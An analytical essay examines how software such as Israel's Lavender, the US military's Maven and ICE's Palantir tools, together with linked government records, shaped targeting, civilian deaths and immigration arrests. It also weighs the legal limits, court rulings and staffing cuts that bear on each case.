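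Two of +972's sources said that early in the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Previously, it had allowed none for low-ranking militants. For senior commanders, it reportedly approved strikes that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. The New York Times supported part of this account in December 2024, reporting that an order on 7 October had authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed, but said it had always followed the law.

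The limit mattered more because of where the army chose to strike. Officers said that the army preferred to attack junior militants at home, usually at night, because they were easiest to find there. It used unguided bombs that could bring down the whole building, to save more expensive bombs. The army says that it chooses munitions partly to reduce harm to civilians and that the clear majority were precision-guided.

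The rules on killing bystanders probably mattered more than the software's errors, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the army carries out 1,000 strikes on homes, each of which kills the target and five relatives, and 10% of the targets are not militants. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians, of whom 5,000 are relatives and 100 are men the software marked by mistake. A perfect review would cancel 100 strikes and save 600 civilians. A rule against killing bystanders would save the 5,000 relatives even if nobody corrected the mistakes. The conclusion holds whenever most targets are correct and most of the dead are their families.

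B.'s account gives some direct evidence that the army's limit on civilian deaths in a strike determined whether officers could act on the software's output. After the first week, he said, the army cut the limit from 15 civilians to five. This made it very difficult to attack, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. The limit later went up again. Officers had the same kind of software throughout.

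The software and the rules reinforced each other. A permissive rule about junior militants has little effect if nobody can find them, and a list of 37,000 people is of limited use if the rules protect their families. A fixed limit also saved time because officers did not have to weigh each case. The count of civilians in a house was partly automated and, according to +972, inaccurate.

Much of the early destruction did not depend on Lavender. In the first five days of the war, the army struck 2,687 targets. It classed half of them as "power targets", a category that included residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence sources said the army bombed these partly to pressure Hamas through the population. One former official said Hamas had something in every building, so an analyst who wanted to justify bombing a tower could always find a reason. Two weeks into the war, around the time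 the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists for general use, Palestinians had already counted the bodies of 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men.

The officers also disagree about when the attacks on junior militants took place. One said they happened only in the first week or two. Another said the army added everyone on Lavender's list to the tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If the first officer is right, most of these attacks came before the reported approval, and Lavender's lists caused fewer deaths than the figure of 37,000 suggests. According to UN figures, 6,120 people, more than half of those killed in the first month, belonged to 1,340 families. This is good evidence of how often bombs hit families, but it does not show which software, if any, had selected their homes.

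The army could therefore have killed thousands of civilians in Gaza without Lavender, and apparently did. It also bombed family homes in 2014, killing 606 members of the families inside. But without automation, it would have struggled to find thousands of little-known men and track each one to his home. The Gospel had been producing targets since before the war, so even the first weeks do not show what the army would have done without AI.

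### Legal findings

Under the laws of war, an attack on a legitimate target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. This test depends on the circumstances of each attack, so it is hard to reconcile with the officers' account of a fixed limit on civilian deaths for every junior militant. The army says it assesses each attack individually. The Lieber Institute, a centre at West Point that studies the law of war, writes that a system set up to help bomb homes with family members inside may be inconsistent with that law.

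International bodies have made graver findings about the war, but these do not depend on how the army generated its targets. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant, mainly over allegations of starvation and the denial of aid. The judges also found reasonable grounds to believe the two men were responsible for intentional attacks on civilians, but said the prosecution's material supported findings on only two incidents. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding Israel rejects.

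In April 2024, UN special rapporteurs linked the software to heavy civilian casualties and described the attacks as crimes against humanity and potentially genocide, according to the OECD incident database entry *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). The rapporteurs are independent experts whose statements do not bind states.

Radeljić (2026) argues in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* that such systems let states evade responsibility by spreading it among programmers, officers and politicians and by blaming deaths on technical errors. That is a real danger, but by the officers' account, people approved Lavender for general use, set the cut-off and decided how many civilians an officer could kill. The army's secrecy about these decisions is a greater obstacle to a prosecutor than the software's complexity.

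### Microsoft's withdrawal

The army also relied on foreign suppliers. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said it had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that the army used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but after the report it ordered a new review. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's work for Israel for more than a year.

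On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence to support parts of the report. The company had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He also said the reviewers had looked at the company's own business records and not at the customer's data, so Microsoft had to learn from journalists what the unit was storing.

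The known effect on the army is small. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August report, well before it lost the services, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision had not damaged the army's operational capabilities. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. A storage supplier is fairly easy to replace, and the unit had several weeks' notice. A refusal could hinder a government more if few companies offered the same product, which may be true of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes such models, has tried to limit the Pentagon's use of them.

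## The US military's Maven system

The most direct claim that AI has replaced people in targeting is about US Army exercises in which about 20 people using a system called Maven reportedly matched a unit that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. In 2026 the United States used Maven in a bombing campaign against Iran, and on the first day US missiles hit a primary school. A state that wanted to kill large numbers of people from the air would also have to find, check and approve targets, though nobody designed Maven for persecution.

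### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones and satellites were collecting far more images than its analysts could look at. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main supplier. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, explains how the resulting software combines drone video, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. The software then ranks the aircraft and other weapons available for a strike, sends the strike request to the officers who have to approve it, and helps staff assess the damage afterwards.

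Much of the saving comes from bringing data together. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that staff used to do this work on eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

### Twenty people and two thousand

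The headcount claim comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The study describes how the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Troops practised finding targets, filtering out unlawful ones and assigning the rest to firing units, first in simulations and later by firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one exercise.

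The study is about how the army acquired the software and has only two sentences on the comparison. Probasco writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its own cell, matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" from the Iraq war. She does not say how she measured performance, how many targets either cell handled or where the figure for Iraq comes from.

The two headcounts may not cover the same kind of staff. Probasco counts the people "in" the corps's cell, but says the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000, which could include people who supported it from elsewhere. The newer cell also had outside support from at least 21 companies that contributed to the software, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers in exercises and on deployments. A summary on the page for CSET's *MWI Podcast* (2024) describes the achievement as targeting artillery, a narrower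 job than planning an air war. The Iraq cell was also working in a real war, where a wrong decision could kill someone.

Cukor's estimate implies that if software gathered all the data and did nothing else, about 60 people could do the work of 2,000. To get down to 20, software would also have to cut the analysis work by two thirds. That is possible, but better satellites and communications since 2003 could account for part of the reduction.

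Both figures leave out the pilots, missile crews and mechanics, and the people who supply them, so neither is a count of the people it takes to bomb a country. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six Army Reserve soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*, the Army had moved members of a sustainment command, which handles logistics, to the site before the war. Probasco also does not say whether the 20 include any lawyers.

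Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later. Many of them probably have little to do with choosing targets, but the growth suggests that a smaller targeting cell does not necessarily mean a smaller military workforce. Army leaders also want firing units to use the software to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

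### The campaign against Iran

C4ISRNET reported that General Michael Kurilla, who had backed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, took elements of it with him when he moved to Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Centcom's chief technology officer then said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. The monitoring group Airwars describes this as the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

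The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was much larger. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials said they had used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The number of targets hit reached 13,000 in the first weeks, according to The Atlantic, as cited in Lebanon24's *تقرير أميركي*.

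CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it calculated the earlier limit. The first day is also a poor test of Maven's effect, because planners could prepare targets before the war began, and the number they hit depended on the supply of aircraft and missiles as well as on software.

There is better evidence about one step, preparing lists of proposed targets and assessing how they fit an operation's aims. Officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg reporters that this used to take staff hours, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

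Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both numbers without supporting data.

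### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. No American targeting error this century has killed more children. Iranian officials gave higher totals, between 168 and 180, but nobody had independently confirmed them in the first weeks, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

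The building stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The site therefore still had its old classification when staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

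The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. In July President Trump still said that nobody would ever be able to establish what had happened. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months.

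A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the military had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

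The case for blaming AI rests mainly on the unnamed officials from the Pentagon inquiry. They said some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people.

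These accounts are compatible. The underlying mistake was an out-of-date record, and nobody has shown that an AI model picked the school out of an image or classified it as military. The officials describe people who skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. In the aircraft experiments on automation bias, people sometimes followed wrong advice, whereas Centcom staff seem to have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. If the officials are right, AI contributed to the deaths through the way people used it, but it is impossible to say how much until the Pentagon publishes its report.

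### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also perform reliably in realistic tests, and the people who use them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

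The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to make this clearer, and the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had been central to the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. The rule requires weapons to be designed to allow for human judgment, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and does not list the evidence a person must see.

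It probably does not govern Maven's target lists, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. Even if it did, the attack on Minab might well have complied with it. The site went through the usual review, which traditionally involves analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Lawyers depend on the facts they are given, and a lawyer who read that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility would have had little reason to object.

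In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum makes the chain of command, not an outside regulator, accountable for AI. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had quietly revised its targeting doctrine. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which AI initiates actions and people monitor it. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official said that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

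### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

Another safeguard was a small group of specialists in protecting civilians. In 2019, after a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. The Biden administration expanded this work after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Michigan Public (2026) explains that the specialists checked that targets were military, helped draw up lists of places not to strike, such as schools, and suggested smaller or more precise weapons.

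Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams in 2025, while the military was making Maven central to its operations. Headcount across several of them fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, although Centcom refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, according to a ProPublica article republished by Talking Points Memo.

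No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the attack. The officials from the inquiry attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the specialists out of the planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never mandatory.

Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. Their claim covers many operations, and some of them had worked on the programme. Bloomberg's reporters thought it unclear whether the specialists' checks would have raised doubts about the school. The specialists would at least have had a fair chance of spotting the problem, since anyone who looked at a recent satellite image could have seen the pitch.

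The specialists would also have needed time. If a proper check takes one person an hour (an illustrative figure), a team of ten could check 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks, while one person would need about six months. Faster targeting therefore called for more of these specialists. Centcom cut only nine jobs, far fewer than the roughly 1,980 in Probasco's comparison, but those nine people had the specific task of finding reasons not to strike.

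### The case that better information reduces mistakes

The military argues that software like Maven can make targeting more accurate as well as faster. The new doctrine says that AI can quickly compare data from several sources to verify it. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. CSIS similarly argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous, because it does the counting and gathering that used to take up analysts' time.

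Minab partly supports this argument, because an analyst had seen that the site was changing, but the warning was in a database that did not feed into targeting. Data integration, which made it easier to find victims in Xinjiang, could have protected people in Minab. After the attack, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, though it's unclear how many or how serious.

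Soldiers can also learn when to distrust the software. Probasco found that operators in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had fallen. But they were in exercises, with developers close by and a regular cycle for fixing problems. Before the attack on Iran, Centcom's staff were under pressure to finalise targets for an overwhelming first day of bombing. Software that saves analysts time will improve accuracy only if commanders let them spend some of that time checking. Someone still has to investigate each anomaly and have the authority to take the target off the list.

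## Linked government data in US immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people for breaking immigration law, deported 483,200 people in the year to September 2026, the most it has ever reported. Supporters see this as an elected government enforcing laws that Congress passed. RedState's *Promises Kept* (2026) says Donald Trump "ran on mass deportations and won". Critics see it as a mass harm, mostly to people without a criminal conviction. CBS News' *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high* describes exit polls from the November midterms in which 58% of voters said enforcement had gone too far, 22% said it was about right and 20% said it had not gone far enough.

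On either view, the campaign shows that linking government data reduces the work of finding people. Tax, health and welfare agencies hold addresses for many people whom ICE would otherwise have to trace one at a time. Unlike the police in Xinjiang, ICE has had to defend some of this data sharing in court, so more is known about how it works.

### What the three systems do

The evidence on ImmigrationOS comes mostly from contracts, which show what ICE wanted to buy but not necessarily what it received. ICE ordered the system from Palantir in April 2025 for an initial $30 million and wanted a prototype by September. It asked for software that would rank people for removal, track those who leave the country on their own, and manage each case from identification to deportation, "minimizing time and resource expenditure", according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating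 System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*.

The evidence is better for a second Palantir tool, ELITE, because the news site 404 Media obtained its user guide and an ICE officer testified about it under oath. The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid* summarises both. ELITE shows possible targets on a map, with each person's photograph, date of birth and immigration number, and a score out of 100 for how likely the address is to be right. An officer can draw a shape on the map and select everyone inside it. The app also affects where ICE goes. The officer, testifying about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, said that agents used it to find areas with many targets and would not bother with a single house where the person had perhaps a 10% chance of living.

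The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, describes a more limited use of ELITE. In its public inventory of AI systems, reproduced in DHS AI Explorer's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS says that ELITE saves officers manual work by extracting addresses from hard-to-read documents such as warrants and criminal records. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that the entry greatly understates what the product does. The entry may cover only part of ELITE, since plotting names on a map needs no AI. But the testimony is strong evidence that officers use ELITE for more than extracting addresses.

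Officers use the Mobile Fortify phone app during encounters to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the image to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems compare it with government records and return possible matches. An ICE privacy document from September 2025 describes a similar app for local police, which would search more than 250 million records and return either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for getting more information from ICE. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, more than 1,000 local agencies could receive it. A sheriff's deputy who knows little about immigration law could then help enforce it, which would increase the number of people available to ICE.

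### The records and who controlled them

No public document lists every data source these systems use. ELITE's user guide lists the Department of Health and Human Services, the immigration service that handles visas and citizenship, and a source called CLEAR, which is probably a commercial product. Jacobs's *The US just got an AI layer for immigration* gives a longer list of records that ICE as a whole can access. The table combines both lists with the records at issue in court, some of which may never have reached ELITE.

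| Records | What they can tell ICE | Who could withhold them |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Last known address | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) |
| Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes | Home address, date of birth, immigration status | Federal health officials and the states |
| Cash welfare | Citizenship or immigration status | Federal welfare officials and the states |
| Vehicles | Registered owner, and journeys from number-plate readers | State motor vehicle departments, local police and private companies |
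| Commercial data | Links to utilities, phones and financial activity | The companies that sell it |

Linking these records spares officers many separate searches and requests. Commercial data is the easiest to obtain because ICE only has to pay for it.

The only public estimate of the effort saved comes from Matthew Elliston, an ICE official. At a border security trade show in May 2026, he said Palantir's technology had raised the agency's success in locating targets from about 27% to nearly 80%. Work that used to take hours now took 10 to 15 minutes, according to The Latin Times. If those success rates are right, officers need about 1,250 attempts to locate 1,000 people, down from about 3,700.

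Elliston's figures come from people in the audience, four of whom spoke to 404 Media for *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*. Harici's *Palantir systems give ICE agents access to 20 million-person target list* notes that 404 Media itself advised some scepticism about the officials' claims. ICE has not published the data behind those claims. The kind of person ICE looks for has also changed. In July 2026, for the first time in Trump's second term, more than half of the people it arrested had neither a conviction nor a pending charge. Even without Palantir, someone who pays taxes and has lived in the same flat for ten years is easier to find than a fugitive.

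### Spending, staff and arrests

Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* puts the contracts behind ICE's enforcement technology at $160 million. A law that Trump signed in July 2025 gave ICE an extra $75 billion, including $45 billion for detention and nearly $30 billion for arrests, transport, deportations and more staff. The technology contracts equal about 0.2% of the $75 billion, so ICE is spending far more on detention and staff than on software.

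In January 2026, DHS announced that ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to more than 22,000, according to Government Executive's *ICE more than doubled its workforce in 2025* (2026). But that month, NOTUS's *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem's Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents* found net growth of only 5,368 employees in federal personnel records, and ICE did not answer questions about the difference. By July, ICE had about 29,000 employees of all kinds, roughly 8,000 (about 38%) more than when Trump took office, according to Berzon and Aleaziz (2026), in *ICE Plans 5,000 New Hires to Help With Deportation Drive*. ICE had hired nearly 12,000 people by the middle of 2026, but thousands of employees left.

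Arrests and deportations reached record levels in the 2026 fiscal year. ICE reported more than 491,000 arrests, and its deportations were 9% higher than in 2025 and 78% higher than in 2024. But TRAC, a data centre at Syracuse University, found that formal removals made up only 63% of deportations in July and August. The rest were voluntary departures and returns.

Sawyer's *ICE Detention Charts, Updated* (2026) shows that the number of people in detention peaked at 71,078 in mid-January 2026, fell in the spring and was 65,861 on 5 August. The Los Angeles Times' *There's not much to be thankful for at ICE centers* (2026) gives roughly 70,000 for late November. International Business Times UK's *'That's Called a Concentration Camp'* reports that ICE has published no detention figures of its own since July, although Congress requires them twice a month. DHS recently bought two more facilities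 in Adelanto, California, for $950 million, so capacity may be growing faster than the number of detainees.

### More work for more officers

ICE deported about 13 people per employee in 2024 and about 17 in 2026, using the July staff figure, but these ratios leave out the many people from outside ICE who helped. Defense One (2025) reported a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, of about 20,000 federal employees from outside ICE working on immigration enforcement. Mother Jones' *Trump's Deportation Machine Has Diverted Some 42,000 Crime Fighters From Other Tasks* (2025) adds more than 13,000 state and local officers. If these helpers together did the work of about 8,400 full-time staff, deportations per person did not rise.

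The software therefore looks much more like a complement to officers than a substitute for them. ICE has a list of 20 million people and arrests about 50,000 a month, so it has plenty of names. The number of officers who can go to the addresses limits arrests. Agents have been under pressure to work seven days a week, and ICE plans to hire another 5,000 people by the end of 2026, most of them deportation officers. Its new target of about 19,000 arrests a week is about 70% above September's pace.

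Software didn't cause the hiring, however, since Congress approved the money in July 2025, before ELITE reached deportation officers' phones the following winter. No one can say how many arrests the app made possible. Uno TV's *ICE registra elevada cifra de dimisiones y despidos* (2026) attributes the record arrests of summer 2026 partly to closer cooperation with state and local police. DHS uses money to encourage this cooperation. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the department pays for partner agencies' equipment and officers' time, according to Axios' *Trump's deportation push is rewiring U.S. policing, ACLU report says* (2026).

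ICE lost more than 2,900 employees in the first half of 2026. More than half of them resigned, compared with about 15% of those who left in 2024. Some may have objected to the work, and others may have disliked the hours. ICE hired about 4,400 people in the same six months, more than it lost.

ICE avoided competitive bidding for ImmigrationOS by arguing that only Palantir could do the job, as ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* notes. An agency that wants to avoid bidding has a reason to call its supplier unique. But if ICE's claim is true, Palantir would be harder to replace than Microsoft was as Unit 8200's storage provider, which gives it more power to obstruct its client. Palantir has shown little sign of using that power. Some employees discussed whether it should end the contract if ICE began acting outside the law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer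 (2025). Internally, the company has defended the work as a way to promote accountability and "enable fair treatment" of immigrants, as 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database* shows.

### The Privacy Act and its matching rules

The Privacy Act of 1974, the general law on federal records about individuals, forbids an agency to disclose someone's record without consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers any "routine use" that the agency has announced in advance and that is compatible with its reason for collecting the record. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so most of the people ICE is looking for have no rights under it. It still matters because government databases hold their records together with those of citizens and permanent residents.

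In 1988 Congress added rules for matching programmes, in which agencies compare their databases by computer. The agencies must have a formal agreement, and they must notify people and let them check the information before acting against them. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) found no public agreement for ELITE and no clear sign that ICE had notified anyone, but they could not establish that ELITE legally counts as a matching programme. The rules mainly cover checks on people who receive benefits or work for the government, and ICE could argue that a search for people to deport falls outside them. ICE would also have a practical reason to resist notifying people, since a letter asking them to confirm their address would warn them that officers were coming.

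### Tax secrecy

The law protects tax records far more strictly. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the IRS from sharing it with other agencies except under stringent conditions. An agency that wants a person's address for a criminal investigation has to supply the address it already has and explain why the information is relevant, so it is not supposed to use the IRS just to find out where someone lives.

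In April 2025 the government agreed on a way to share the data anyway. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, resigned soon afterwards, and news reports attributed her departure to the agreement. Her resignation drew attention to the plan but did not stop it because, as at Józefów, other people were available to do the job.

That summer ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. It also processed requests that gave the address as unknown. ICE named the same contact person in every case, as MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) reports. The IRS returned 47,289 records, fewer than 4% of those requested, before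 a judge blocked the procedure.

This is an unusually clear example of automation removing people who could have refused. At ten minutes per request, one IRS employee would have needed about 120 years of working time to review the batch. Individual review would have limited the number of cases, as it did in Australia before Robodebt.

On 8 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington kept in place a block on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with ICE. The judges objected that the IRS was processing millions of records automatically without reviewing them individually, and found the procedure "likely contrary to law", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. They warned that officials who wilfully disclose tax information face civil and criminal penalties. ICE can still make requests that meet the legal conditions. DHS disagreed with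 the ruling and said it would keep using "all available legal tools" to find people with deportation orders.

In a second lawsuit, Judge Indira Talwani had issued an injunction against the IRS in February. The New Republic's *We're About to Learn How DOGE Helped ICE Get Taxpayer Data* reports that she later ordered the government to hand over internal messages about the role of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, in the sharing of tax and Social Security data. Outside groups won court orders against the data sharing, which the resignation could not stop, but ICE had already received the 47,289 records.

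### Health and welfare records

The courts have given health records less protection. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that federal health officials could give ICE the home addresses, dates of birth and immigration status of Medicaid patients without lawful status, even in the states that had sued to prevent it. The officials then sent ICE far more than he had allowed. One file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens, and another, from 7 January, covered millions of people, many of them in the country legally.

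NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reports that Chhabria paused the sharing in late May and that ICE was supposed to delete the data. In July the government admitted that health officials had sent the larger file again by mistake. ICE said it had deleted that copy and had not used it for enforcement, but a wider search the next day found that half a dozen users still had the January version. ICE had also passed the data to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir said it had purged the data on the government's instructions and that its customers control their own data. An ICE official conceded that the agency could not be certain it had found every copy, a problem the Dutch also had with paper lists after the war.

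In September Chhabria told the states and the government to agree on the limits of his order, because he was unsure how it should apply to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation (Lotshaw 2026, *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*). The government wants him to widen the order to cover most immigrants without permanent status.

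The states had less success with cash welfare records. Twenty-two of them, with other plaintiffs, sued to stop the federal government from giving recipients' records to DHS. On 28 September Judge James Boasberg refused to block the sharing while the case continues. He found it plausible that immigrant families would leave the programme out of fear, but the states had no evidence from recipients that any would. RedState's *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access* (2026), which welcomed the decision, stresses that he did not rule on whether the policy is lawful. Earlier that month, a New York judge had turned down a similar request from nonprofits, also for lack of proven harm (Lotshaw, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*, 2026).

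A state can obstruct the federal government more effectively if it never hands over the data. In 2025 more than 20 states refused to give the Department of Agriculture detailed records on food aid recipients, and that October a federal judge stopped the department from cutting their funding in response. With Medicaid and cash welfare, the federal government already had the records, so the states could only ask a court to restrict how it used them.

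### ELITE's missing privacy assessment

A 2002 law requires federal agencies to assess the privacy risks of new technology that handles personal information and to publish the results. In September 2026, The Intercept reported that DHS had never published an assessment for ELITE. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), five ICE officials from different regions said the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone. A recently hired officer said it was among the first apps new recruits receive, and that they could use it before passing a full background check. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to The Intercept.

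This could involve many people, as Berzon and Aleaziz found that nearly 7,500 employees were still waiting for full checks in late September. An officer looking up a former partner or neighbour is a different danger from the state-directed harm critics fear, but the same access makes both easier.

The missing assessment seems to be part of a wider pattern. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer at DHS, told The Intercept that the department had published one assessment in the past year, compared with 228 during her three and a half years in the job, according to Direct Message News' *ICE gave 12,000 new hires access to a surveillance tool* (2026). An assessment would tell courts and the public which databases ELITE searches and how someone could correct a wrong record, though it could not stop the system.

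ELITE is also not subject to the government's rules for high-risk AI. DHS first presumed the app was "high-impact" but then decided it was not, reasoning that its output is address data and not a principal basis for decisions with legal consequences. The officer's testimony about Woodburn makes that reasoning hard to accept, at least as a description of how agents chose where to go. DHS does classify Mobile Fortify as high-impact.

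### Mistaken identity

DHS says Mobile Fortify's matches are advisory and officers have to confirm them, according to La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*. A report by three advocacy groups claims that ICE officials have treated a match as definitive and could disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. The report also says agents have used the app more than 100,000 times, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. DHS has not published an error rate from the field, so it is impossible to estimate how many of those scans named the wrong person.

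Officers also need enough training to recognise a bad match. The DHS inspector general found that ICE had cut basic training for recruits without police experience from 543 hours to 297. The cuts included instruction on the agency's legal powers. Scripps News' *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training, watchdog finds* reports that investigators found no sign of analysis behind the cuts. ICE accepted all the inspector general's recommendations, including extra training for officers who had taken the short course.

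Some mistakes happen because a record is tied to an object, and someone other than the registered owner is using it. A Minneapolis woman who watches ICE operations told NPR (2026) that officers had called her by the name of her wife, to whom the car she drives is registered. According to Israeli officers, Lavender made the same kind of mistake with borrowed phones, with far worse results.

ProPublica has documented 519 US citizens whom immigration agents held between January 2025 and 21 October 2026, 70 of them minors. Kocher (2026), in *This Week by the {Immigration} Numbers (October 31, 2026)*, quotes a ProPublica reporter as saying that ICE acknowledges almost all of these incidents but does not call them arrests or detentions. ProPublica counts anyone held against their will for any length of time and considers the total an undercount. The figure does not measure software errors, because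 agents can detain a citizen without consulting any database.

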